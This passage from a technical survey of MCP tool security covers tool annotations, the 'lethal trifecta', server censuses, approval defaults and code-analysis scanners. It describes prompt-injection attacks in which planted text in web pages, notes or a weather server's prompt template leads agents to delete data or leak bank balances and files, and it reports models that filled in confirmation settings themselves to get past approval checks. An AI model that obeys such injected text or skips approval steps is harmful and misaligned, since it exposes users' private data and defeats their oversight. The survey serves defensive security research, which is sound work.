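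Clients also need to decide which servers to trust. The maintainers report that most clients trust all installed servers equally. That would have failed in Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration, where the user had installed the malicious server. It also doesn't protect against a supplier who changes a tool's annotations after installation. Dumbris suggests running a proxy between the agent and its servers, which could warn the user when annotations change or infer them from the tool's behavior.

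Marketplaces also check tool annotations. According to Nuri, by October 2026 both Anthropic's connector directory and OpenAI's plugin review required annotations and rejected servers whose annotations did not match their tools. These reviews give suppliers a reason to annotate accurately, which the specification does not, but they do not protect users who install servers from elsewhere.

### What a host can do with a hint

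Hosts most often use tool annotations to decide when to ask the user for approval. A host might run a trusted server's read-only tools without asking, but display a warning before running a destructive one. The maintainers also describe using annotations to give a company's internal servers more trust than strangers' servers, help users understand their tools, and inform a policy engine, which is software that applies an organization's rules to each call. For example, a rule might block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data.

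That rule addresses the lethal trifecta directly, but the host needs to know which tools read private data, and no current hint identifies them. The maintainers recognize that no annotation on a single tool can describe what else the user has connected. They also advise against relying on a hint where an owner needs a guarantee. Preventing data from leaving calls for network controls or a sandbox.

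A host that automatically approves read-only tools could let an agent leak a file without asking the user, even if every tool is labeled accurately. `read_files` and `web_fetch` both qualify as read-only, since neither changes anything. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference for programmers, describes read-only tools as having no side effects beyond the computing resources they use. Yet the two tools together are enough to leak a file, as in the office example.

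Nuri's October 2026 survey of clients suggests that they now commonly use the read-only hint to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. VS Code runs read-only tools without asking. ChatGPT treats a tool without the hint as a write action that needs confirmation. Claude can skip the prompt for a read-only tool and always asks before running a destructive one. None of the clients acted on the idempotent hint by default, and Nuri found no documented use of annotations in Cursor, Windsurf or Zed.

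### Proposals for sensitivity, egress and reversibility

People who want to extend the hints have to submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). The best known is SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. It would label the data a tool returns as well as the tool itself. According to a November 2025 summary in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a server could mark a result as sensitive, private, from an open world or possibly malicious, and record where it came from. It could also label each search result in a list separately.

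No static tag is right for every call to GitHub's file reader, because the tool can read both private and public repositories. With SEP-1913's labels on results, the server could mark a file from a private repository and leave a public one unmarked.

The proposal also has rules for carrying labels through a session. Dumbris explains that the sensitivity level can rise but never fall, and that a true-or-false label stays on once any result has set it. This resembles the closure calculation in the office example, where the analyst only adds tags. A host could let an agent post publicly until it reads something private, then require approval for every later post. But the labels would still come from the server, and SEP-1913 would not by itself make a host act on them. By contrast, software enforces Microsoft's run-time labels.

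A separate discussion in March 2026, framed around the lethal trifecta, included a suggestion to add three tool hints. The table compares them with the existing ones.

| Suggested hint | What it would identify | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | Tools that access or return sensitive data | A label for private data |
| `egressHint` | Tools that can send data outside the system | A label for egress |
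| `reversibleHint` | Tools whose effects somebody can undo | A way to separate moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently |

With the first two suggestions, the office assistant's private data and egress tags would be right. The untrusted input tag would still depend on the open-world hint, which `send_mail` and `create_event` also have. The leak rule would therefore give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 findings, twice the correct number, unless the maintainers also narrowed the open-world hint to mean only that a tool may return text written by outsiders. None of the suggestions covers execution.

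The specification has not yet adopted any of these ideas. Nuri reported in October 2026 that SEP-1913 was still a draft, that the maintainers had accepted no proposal for new annotations, and that the latest revision, from July, kept the same hints and defaults. An interest group formed to review the proposals can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four drafts for the group to discuss, including SEP-1913, but has no separate entry for the egress or reversible hints.

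The slow pace is partly deliberate. The maintainers want each new hint to change something a client does, and they ask whether it would still be useful if some servers set it incorrectly. If a proposal depends on the hint being true, they consider it a contract, which belongs in the systems that control access or run the tool. By that test, `egressHint` could reasonably serve as a warning, since a host could ask for approval when an agent that has read private data tries to use a tool marked with it. But the absence of the hint would not reliably show that a tool cannot leak data.

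Demand is also divided. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want many more labels. About 17% of users of GitHub's server turn on its read-only mode, which is the closest thing in wide use to filtering tools by their annotations.

### The labels on 98,291 tools

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how suppliers use the four existing hints. Their snapshot of the official MCP registry on July 27, 2026 contained 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded about half, which had no remote address, because examining those servers would have meant running their code. They asked each of the other 9,234 for its list of tools but did not call any. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

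Publishers had set at least one hint on 74.0% of the tools and all four on 61.7%. But one publisher accounted for 45.0% of the tools and had set all four hints on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four. The combination of read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which Trofimov and Novikov call the large publisher's template, appeared on 39.9% of all the tools but 7.3% of those from other publishers. That publisher's labels may still be accurate, since they would suit a large collection of public data lookups, but they make the overall percentages a poor measure of how carefully publishers in general label their tools.

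`destructiveHint` is the most relevant hint for combination rules like TF002. Suppliers had set it on 65.8% of the tools, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. It applied to only 12.9% of all tools, and only 3.1%, or roughly 3,000 tools, were marked as potentially destructive. Without the dominant publisher, these last two figures are similar, at 11.7% and 3.2%.

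The 3.1% does not measure how many tools are destructive. Another 26.0% of the tools had no hints, and a host that follows the defaults has to treat those as destructive too. Such a host would treat at least 29% of the tools as potentially destructive, and most of its warnings would be due to missing labels. Without the dominant publisher's tools, the share would be about half.

The census also leaves out servers that run only on the user's machine. These may well include a larger share of tools that edit local files or run commands.

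### Who approves a destructive call

A tool annotation protects users only if something stops the call. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require a particular mechanism. The host can prompt the user before forwarding the call. The server can instead ask the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation, but this works only if the host can relay the question.

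*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., November 2026) examines both servers and hosts. In one example, a server's tool for deleting a database asks the user to confirm, but goes ahead if the host cannot relay the question. Some popular hosts neither relay such questions nor prompt the user themselves, so an agent running on one of them can delete the database without asking anyone.

The researchers read the source code of 1,000 server repositories from the official registry: the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is broader than the MCP hint and overlaps with the egress and execution tags. A program picked out tools that looked destructive, and two AI models classified a sample of 366 and judged 269 to be destructive. Two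 people checked 60 of the classified tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58.

The program that picked out the tools missed 83% of the destructive ones in 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues examined in full. After correcting for this, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). About 70% have neither a confirmation nor a destructive label, and 20% have only the label. In most of the rest, the confirmation is a setting that the model can supply itself.

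They also traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. By default, 16 of the applications and all the kits had no approval step, 32 hosts in total. Labelling a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41. The conflict with Nuri's survey is smaller than it seems, because Nuri included optional modes and commercial products such as ChatGPT. Goose, for instance, can use the read-only hint in one of its modes, but it asks for no approval in a default installation.

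Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs where the host was an application, the tool would run without enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which the researchers assessed from documentation, lowers this share to 47.5%, and using all 41 open-source hosts raises it to 74.9%. Each application counts equally, however widely it is used, so the share does not measure the proportion of real destructive calls that run without approval.

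The pairs allowed the researchers to calculate what different defaults would achieve. The table covers the 25 applications.

| Default | Destructive pairs without approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current behaviour | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's label is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
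| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying questions would help very little because so few servers ask any. The big improvement comes from having hosts prompt for every tool that lacks a read-only or non-destructive label, as a host would if it applied MCP's defaults and trusted the servers. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with a label that would switch off the prompt. Some of these labels may not be mistakes. A supplier could reasonably mark an email sender as non-destructive because sending a message deletes nothing, although the researchers' definition counts it as destructive. Hosts could catch some of these cases by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools. The 5.4% is also somewhat low because it leaves out the tools that the program failed to flag. With those included, the figure for all 41 hosts is at least 10.6%.

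The extra prompts could undo some of the benefit. In Anthropic's test, most people approved a clearly dangerous command, and more prompts for harmless actions seem unlikely to make them more attentive. Yao and colleagues measured whether users would be prompted but did not test whether they would read the prompt. The 82.6% covers only tools that the program had wrongly flagged as destructive, so it is not the share of all harmless calls that would need approval. A correctly labelled file reader, for example, would still run without a prompt.

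They also tested whether missing approval steps matter when an attacker is involved. Agents built with four of the kits had to tidy a list of notes that contained an injected instruction to delete another note. Four of the five low-cost models they used carried out the deletion in 479 of 960 runs. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. When the only safeguard was a destructive label, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. When the tool required a confirmation setting, 127 of 169 attempts succeeded, and the models often supplied the setting themselves, even if the injected text had not mentioned it. More expensive models may resist the injection better, but the label and the setting offered little protection once a model tried to obey it.

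If servers refused unless a person answered, the gap would close completely, but most hosts cannot relay the question, so 71.0% of the destructive pairs would stop working. Some of those refusals would be unnecessary because the host would already have prompted the user, but the server could not detect this. Yao and colleagues propose that hosts signal to servers when they obtain human approval themselves, so that a server would need to refuse only when nobody had been asked.

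## A census of 12,230 tools and tests of ten tool chains

MCP's annotations have no label for private data, so nobody can use them to count how many published tools could take part in a data leak. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) counted such tools among 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, using MCP-SEC, a system that tags tools from their descriptions and then runs them. The researchers then linked some of the tools together to test whether an agent would leak data through them.

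### How MCP-SEC tags a tool

MCP-SEC sorts tools into external ingestion, privacy access and network access tools, which correspond to the tags for untrusted input, private data and egress.

The servers came from two hosting platforms, Pulse MCP and MCP Market, and a community list called Awesome MCP Servers. The researchers kept only servers that come as ready-made packages and start with one standard command on the user's machine. Trofimov and Novikov's census of annotations, by contrast, covered only servers with a remote address.

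The tagging has four steps:

1. A language model reads the names, descriptions and input formats of all of a server's tools together. It assigns each tool to any classes that fit and gives its reasons.
2. Three people review the labels and settle disagreements by majority vote.
3. The system gets the coding application Cursor to use each tagged tool, once for every class it belongs to. Where they can, the researchers plant fake secrets or marked text, so that they can see whether the tool really read or sent it.
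4. A language model reads the log of each run and judges whether the tool did what its label implies. The three reviewers check these judgments too.

Zhao and colleagues compared the model's first-step labels with the reviewers' decisions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the reviewers accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that the model had also assigned.

| Tag | Precision | Recall |
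|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Private data | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Egress | 81.1% | 99.6% |
| Overall | 85.5% | 98.0% |

Snyk publishes no such figures for its scanner, so these are a useful indication of how well a language model can tag tools. If errors are independent, the model would find all three tags in a grant with one tool for each about 95% of the time (0.992 × 0.958 × 0.996). False alarms are a bigger problem, because when the model assigns each of the three tags to a different tool, all three would be right only about 60% of the time (0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811). Errors compound when a rule depends on several tags, so a person should check the tags before anyone removes a tool because of them.

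The 98% recall is probably an overestimate. The reviewers saw the model's summary and reasoning and spent an average of 21 seconds per tool, so they may have been inclined to agree with it. They agreed with each other fairly well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the model and the reviewers both relied on the tools' descriptions, so neither would notice a capability that a supplier had left out. The model found nearly everything a person would find in the same text, but the tools may be able to do more.

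### From 5,666 flagged tools to 1,062

| Stage | Tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 12,230 | 100% |
| Flagged from descriptions | 5,666 | 46.3% |
| Confirmed by running them | 1,062 | 8.7% |

Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, 487 bring in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 send data out. These counts add up to more than the total because 19 tools belong to more than one class.

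When the researchers tried to run the flagged tools, they did not confirm a risky capability in 4,604 of them, more than four-fifths of those flagged. This does not show that the 4,604 are harmless. At a precision of 85.5%, wrong labels would account for only about 800 of them, leaving roughly 3,800 whose descriptions do suggest a risky capability.

Many of those tests probably could not have succeeded. About 30% of the servers needed an access token for an outside service that the researchers could not sign up for because it required, for example, a credit card or a company login. Other servers needed a database, a Kubernetes cluster or a desktop application, and several did not run reliably even when correctly set up. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many tools dropped out for each reason, so we don't know how many are actually harmless.

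A tool that failed because the researchers had no account will work for a company that has one. The missing tools may also be riskier than average, because services that require a credit card or a company login seem more likely than a public weather feed to hold customer records or send messages. So 8.7% is best read as a minimum. The description-based figure, about 40% after allowing for wrong labels, is closer to a maximum, at least for capabilities that suppliers mention. An owner who tests tools in the same way should keep a tag when a test fails for lack of credentials, and remove it only if the tool runs and turns out to lack that capability.

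The census does not count tools for execution or persistent write; Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work. They do describe how an attacker could use planted text to run commands or alter startup files through an agent.

### Only two servers had all three capabilities

The confirmed tools were spread over 370 servers, or 27.2% of the total. Of these servers, 82 had more than 100 stars on GitHub, and several had more than 1,000. Only two servers had all three capabilities, as did two individual tools. One of these tools runs any shell command, so it can download a page, read a file and upload it, like the office assistant's `run_code` without its restrictions.

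A company that reviewed servers one at a time and rejected any with the full trifecta would reject two out of 1,360. But one confirmed tool for each tag can be picked in about 37.6 million ways (487 × 406 × 190), nearly all of them across different servers. Most of those combinations will never occur in a real host. A more realistic question is how soon an ordinary user who keeps adding servers would have tools with all three tags.

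Of the 1,360 servers, 128 had confirmed tools for untrusted input, 155 for private data and 96 for egress. If a user chose servers at random, the chance of getting all three kinds of tool would be roughly 5% with five servers, 21% with ten and 60% with twenty.

Real users don't choose servers at random, and their choices probably raise the risk. Egress was most common among communication and email servers (37.0% of them), private data among development and testing servers (29.1%), and untrusted input among social media servers (27.8%). A developer might well want one server of each kind, and would then have at least a 3% chance of completing the trifecta, more than double the chance with three random servers. The calculation leaves out the tools for reading files and web pages that many hosts already have.

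In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) showed how easily two servers can complete the set. They connected Claude Desktop to a server for one author's Monzo bank account and to a weather server, which they had made by adding fewer than 25 lines of code to an official MCP example. The setup took less than two hours. When the user asked for a forecast, instructions from the weather server led the agent to look up the bank balance and send it, along with the user's location, to a free web address that records whatever it receives.

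The banking server had the tag for private data but not those for untrusted input or sending data out, so a reviewer would have had little reason to reject it. The weather server had the other two. Its hostile instructions were in a prompt template, a ready-made request that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools. An analyst who looked only at the tools would have found the one that sent data out but could have missed the untrusted input, so tags need to cover everything a server can put into the model's context.

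This was a single demonstration, with no claim about how often the attack would work. The user was one of the researchers and approved every tool call, including the one that sent the balance. A real victim would have to install the malicious server, have a bank connected, and not question a weather service's request for bank information. Zhao and colleagues study an attacker who needs none of this, because all the servers are legitimate and the attacker only has to plant text where an agent will read it.

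### Ten chains, one hundred trials

To test whether the confirmed tools would work together, Zhao and colleagues picked ten tools for each capability, favouring popular servers, and arranged them into ten chains. They built nine chains by randomly combining tools from different servers, and the tenth from three tools on one Microsoft 365 server. They ran each chain ten times. In each trial, a user made a routine request in Cursor that caused the agent to read a page or message containing hidden instructions. They counted a trial as a success only if private data reached the intended recipient.

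| Source of outside text | Private data | Way out | Leaks in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Local file | Gmail message | 8 |
| Web page | Another tool's configuration | Notion page | 7 |
| Web page | Excel spreadsheet | Feishu document | 6 |
| Web page | Slack channel history | Instantly campaign | 4 |
| Gmail message | Record of recent tool calls | New issue | 3 |
| Microsoft 365 mail | Microsoft 365 mail | Microsoft 365 mail | 3 |
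| Web page | Environment variables | Slack message | 2 |
| Web page | Linear projects | Monday.com item | 2 |
| Web page | Database query | Linear issue | 1 |
| Web page | Monday.com board | Discogs collection folder | 0 |

Nine of the ten chains leaked at least once, the result Zhao and colleagues emphasize, but only 36 of the 100 trials leaked. Both can be true because a chain with a 20% chance of leaking in each trial has an 89% chance of leaking at least once in ten trials. "Nine of ten" is more relevant to someone mapping a tool grant, since it confirms that combinations assembled from a list of tags usually work in practice. The 36% is an estimate of how often one set of planted instructions succeeded with the models Cursor was using at the time.

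The table also shows how many tools can have egress. Several chains ended with the agent creating a document, an issue or a folder. A tool that creates these needs the egress tag as well as the persistent write tag if an outsider can read what the agent writes, but an analyst might assign only the persistent write tag.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that chains leak more often when their tools have related functions. Their clearest example is the chain that never leaked, which combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a record collection. Other results fit less well. The chain of three Microsoft 365 tools, which all handle the same user's mail, leaked in only three trials, while a chain of a web request, a spreadsheet and a Feishu document leaked in six. With ten trials per chain, chance could explain that difference. The researchers also had no separate measure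 of how related the tools were.

An analyst should flag the record-collection chain even though it leaked nothing in ten trials. That result is consistent with a true leak rate as high as 26%, and an attacker can try other wording.

All the trials ran with approval prompts turned off, as many users choose to do. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users turn on full automatic approval.

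### The same chain with different models

The researchers then tested one chain with several models in five applications. The chain fetches a web page, reads a local file and sends a Gmail message. They wrote the planted instructions in three styles and ran each combination five times. The table shows the combined results for each model.

| Model | Leaks | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
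| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 | 16% |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 60 | 75% |

All these agents had the same three capabilities, so a combination rule would have flagged every one. Whether they leaked data depended mostly on the model. This is strong evidence that capability tags alone cannot predict how often harm will occur.

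The application also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1, which leaked in nine of 15 trials in OpenAI's Codex and three of 60 in the other applications. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model behaved similarly in different applications, but given GPT-4.1's results, a model's behaviour in one application may not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

Cursor's automatic setting, which chooses a model for the user, leaked in nine of 15 trials. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never leaked in the same application with the same tools, so a user who left the automatic setting on had much less protection than one who picked either of those models.

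### What better models do to the case for mapping

All of these models are now out of date, and their successors are harder to hijack. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card, reports that adaptive attacks on the coding version of the test succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

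The trend continued in the autumn. Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, was its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for injections hidden in outside content. Two days later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results weaken one argument for mapping. In 2025, someone who gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a web reader, private files and an email tool could expect planted instructions to succeed more than half the time. For an agent with one of the best current models, the same map shows a worst case that will rarely happen. If the agent has nothing very valuable to leak, its owner might reasonably leave the flagged combination in place.

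The argument is still strong when a leak would be serious. Even at the 0.09% success rate in the test that Anthropic commissioned, about nine of 10,000 hostile emails would succeed. The result could be a nuisance, such as misleading calendar entries, or a disaster, such as a stolen customer database, and the owner can tell which is possible only by examining the tools.

Resistance to attack can also vary widely with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in which every attack failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded by that point. If the attempts had been independent, nearly every attack would have succeeded within 200 attempts,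 so some situations must have been much harder to exploit than others. Newer models do better, but an owner should still check that a low success rate was measured with tools similar to their own agent's.

The model may also change while the tools stay the same. The owner may switch to a cheaper model, or the host may switch models automatically, as Cursor does. Yao and colleagues found in November 2026 that cheap models remain vulnerable. Limiting the grant gives the owner some protection whichever model is running, but an owner who relies on the model's resistance has to check it again after every change.

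### The trifecta in 98 of 100 agents

MCP-SEC confirmed the full trifecta on two of 1,360 servers, while *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) found it in 98 of 100 finished agent products. The products came from ten classes, such as coding agents, browser agents and customer service agents. The two exceptions were a general assistant and a data engineering agent. The studies used different methods, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the gap is to be expected because a server usually does one kind of job, while vendors build agents to do several.

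Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* sets out the method behind the 98%. Each agent gets three yes-or-no answers based on its documented default settings:

- Does it take in content written by anyone other than its operator?
- Can it read private or privileged data?
- Does it have any default channel for sending data outside the operator's trusted systems?

A series of AI models collects public documents about each product, builds a profile and scores it. Other AI models check the results, and people review what they flag and approve the final list. Adversa AI acknowledges that the process is not fully deterministic and that two raters could score the same agent differently.

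The three questions correspond closely to the untrusted input, private data and egress tags. But Neelou and colleagues once describe the third part as the ability to "execute tools", which is much broader than sending data out. They also write that some classes, including contained conversational bots, score lower because they lack part of the trifecta, although by their own count every conversational agent has all three parts. These inconsistencies make the exact figure doubtful. They probably don't affect the general conclusion, since it would be surprising if many commercial agents read no outside text or couldn't send anything out.

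The 98% is a share of the products the researchers selected to represent each class and the main vendors, not of all agents in use. They excluded products that only chat and required at least two features from a list that includes using tools and acting autonomously. That requirement alone would raise the share with the trifecta. The assessment also covers each product as it ships, so it does not account for companies that have turned off web access or restricted outgoing mail.

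Neelou and colleagues overstate the risk when they conclude that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production. They checked whether the capabilities were present and deliberately ignored defences, and results for current models show that most attempts against the best ones fail.

An operator learns almost nothing from a trifecta flag that applies to 98% of the agents on the list. The flag cannot help a buyer choose between them or help a security team decide which to fix first. Kirin's warnings, by contrast, stood out because they were rare.

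Adversa AI's own scoring makes limited use of the flag. It raises the attack surface score of an agent with the trifecta to 4.8 out of 10 if the score would otherwise be lower. It scores defences separately, and the two scores together distinguish the products much better than the flag does. Of the products, 40% have a large attack surface and weak defences, while only 11% have a large attack surface and strong defences. The defence scores are less certain, though, because public evidence such as published research or inspectable code supports only 17% of the credit that the researchers gave.

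The flag is more useful when an operator applies it to a particular grant instead of a product, since a narrower access token or a similar restriction may remove the flag. Two customer service agents may both be flagged, one because it can send any customer's record to any address and the other because it can put a delivery date in a reply. The operator can tell them apart by asking who can write the text each agent reads, which records it can open and where it can send them.

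## AgentFlow and other ways to read capabilities from code

The census of 12,230 tools began with tool descriptions, and MCP's hints come from the suppliers who write those descriptions. The descriptions and hints don't necessarily match what the program does when an agent calls the tool. If the source code is available, an analyst can instead work out the tool's capabilities from the code, or run the tool and record what happens.

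### When the description and the code disagree

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tool descriptions with the tools' code on 2,214 Python MCP servers to measure how often the descriptions are wrong. They called a tool inconsistent if it did something other than what its description promised, or if it had an effect the description left out. Honest developers can cause such inconsistencies by changing the code without updating the description, or by describing a feature they never finish.

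| Description | What the code does | An analyst's likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF file to Markdown | Uploads the file to an outside service | Missing the egress tag |
| Echoes a message | Adds a secret key to the reply | Missing the private data tag |
| Runs queries "safely" on a salaries database | Runs any database command and saves the changes | Missing the persistent write tag |
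| Submits a trading order after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking | Counting on an approval step that does not exist |

DCIChecker collects the code behind each tool, including helper functions up to three calls deep, and notes any sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then compares this code with the tool's description. When asked whether the two were consistent, the model found only 47% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample of 400 tools. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found every mismatch, but 21% of its reports were wrong. DCIChecker therefore uses both prompts, and a third to settle disagreements. On the same sample, this gave 96.0% precision and 97.5% recall.

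That recall is probably too high for the full set of tools. The sample had equal numbers of tools that DCIChecker had passed and flagged, but in the full set it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools in the sample were inconsistent. At that rate, DCIChecker missed about 380 tools in the full set, and its recall was closer to 83%.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools (9.9%), or 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a description; the other 2,170 had none. Inconsistent tools appeared on 35% of the servers, but 8.3% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

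Many of these mismatches would not hide a capability. In the most common kind, 35.4% of the total, the description overstated what the code could do, which is more likely to make an analyst add an unnecessary tag than miss one. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools, and some of those only used too much disk space or computing power. Even so, a scanner that reads only descriptions is unlikely to detect the PDF converter's upload. Snyk's Agent Scan, which has a different purpose, raised an alert of at least medium severity for 50 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-checked sample.

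### From function calls to effects

The simplest way to use the code is to search it for calls to sensitive functions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, did this for 2,562 MCP servers and found network functions in 1,438 (56%), system functions (such as those that start other programs) in 1,237, file functions in 613 and low-level memory functions in 25. These counts show that a capability is present somewhere in a server, but not which tool uses it or whether private data could reach the network call. The 56% figure is not alarming in itself, because any server that contacts an online service needs a network function.

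Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers use dangerous functions more aggressively, because servers with ten or fewer GitHub stars accounted for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. But the totals for all the groups add up to 2,562, the number of servers studied, so they appear to count servers, not calls. As shares of each group, the figures for system and file functions show the opposite pattern. For example, system functions appear in 45% of the servers with ten or fewer stars and in 68% of those with 101 to 1,000.

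A more informative analysis follows data through the code. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, a paper from Brown University, summarize each tool in a "synopsis" that links its inputs to its effects. Their example is a tool that, according to its description, writes text to a file. The code also reports the length of the text to an outside metrics service. The synopsis has three lines:

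- the path can affect a file write;
- the text can affect a file write;
- the text can affect a network write.

An analyst could turn this directly into two tags, persistent write and egress. The description reveals only the first. The synopsis is conservative because it does not distinguish sending the text from sending only its length. The analysis uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so a prompt injection cannot influence it.

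Such an analysis cannot determine which file the agent will choose, so it has to assume that the tool could write anywhere. A policy based on the synopsis alone would block legitimate work. Adam and colleagues have developers wrap each effect in a small sandbox that receives a policy with every call, and use the code analysis to check that every effect is wrapped. They replayed three coding sessions, each in a legitimate and a harmful version. The combined method gave the right result in all six cases, while policies based on the synopses alone blocked the three harmful versions and one legitimate one. Their prototype covers tools written in Rust. Python and JavaScript are harder to analyse reliably, and the analysis cannot trace what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services.

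*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner that applies one set of rules to both Python code and tool descriptions, so it can use whichever reveals more. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) tracks data from the agent's arguments into sensitive operations, and from outside sources back to the model. A tool with the second kind of flow gets the untrusted input tag. The analysis found 549 groups of candidate problems across 15,452 server repositories, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

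These methods examine tools one at a time. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a call graph, which shows which functions in a program call which others, cannot reveal a combination of tools. The tools don't call each other, because the model calls each one in turn, and its decision to do so appears nowhere in the code. The paper's system, SCAN-MCP, adds the missing links by working out which tools can leave behind a file or other state that another tool uses.

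SCAN-MCP analysed 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved chains of tools. The researchers tested 150 reports in a sandbox and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved chains. When they ran only the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains, the harmful effect never occurred, which is good evidence that the combination was responsible. But SCAN-MCP links only tools on the same server, and in the census of 12,230 tools nearly all the possible trifectas combined tools from different servers.

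### AgentFlow's three graphs

AgentFlow, presented in *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, July 2026), analyses the agent program, where a developer decides which tools each agent gets. It covers Python programs that use any of five agent frameworks, which are libraries for connecting models to tools, memory and other agents. A developer may give an agent a tool by putting the tool's name in a list. The framework then lets the agent call the tool, but an ordinary code analyser detects only a list. AgentFlow has rules for 143 framework features like this one.

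It uses them to build a graph with six kinds of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (mainly tools), memory, and control policies such as approval requirements. Three sets of edges connect the same nodes.

| Graph | What an edge means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Two things belong together | An agent and a tool in its list |
| Control flow | Execution can pass from one to the other | An agent calls a tool or hands over to another agent |
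| Data flow | Information can pass from one to the other | A tool returns a web page to an agent |

The component graph shows which tools each agent has been granted. AgentFlow analysed 98 of the 100 projects in a sample and recovered 1,008 links between agents and their tools, prompts, models, memory or other agents. One of the inventory tools that Wang and colleagues compared it with listed 3,615 items to AgentFlow's 2,295, but no links. Without links, a list of components cannot show whether the same agent has both the mail reader and the database query tool.

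The data-flow graph can also show the shared notes in the office example as a path from one agent through the memory to the other. AgentFlow includes every path the program permits because it cannot predict which ones the model will use.

### The prompt-to-tool query on three nodes

To find risks, AgentFlow searches for a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive capability *c* that meet three conditions:

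1. A path in the data-flow graph leads from *p* to *a*.
2. A path in the control-flow graph leads from *a* to *c*.
3. A data-flow edge from *a* to *c* carries arguments.

In this example, *p* is a prompt containing a customer's message, *a* is a support agent and *c* is a tool that sends email. The table shows the expected result for four versions of this program.

| Version of the program | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Reported |
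|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the message and writes the email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The message goes only to a different, unconnected agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The developer never gives the agent the email tool | Yes | No | No | No |
| The tool takes no arguments and always sends the same alert | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last version shows the effect of the third condition. A hostile customer might still get the agent to send many alerts, but could not choose the recipient or the text. A check based only on which tools the agent has would treat this tool like any other email sender.

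Unlike the leak rule, the query does not check whether the agent can read private data. It also starts from prompts, whereas a hostile web page reaches an agent as a tool result. The data-flow graph includes tool results, so an analyst could write another query that traces a path from a web reader, through an agent with access to private data, to an egress tool. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for unsafe tool combinations as a future use of the graph.

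Approval steps do not remove a finding either, at least as the paper defines the query. In its main example, a research agent can hand over to a second agent, whose email tool always requires approval. The control-flow path from the second agent to the email tool still satisfies condition 2, even though it passes through the approval policy. Counting such paths is reasonable for a worst-case analysis, but an owner who wants to know whether an approval step covers every route needs a different check.

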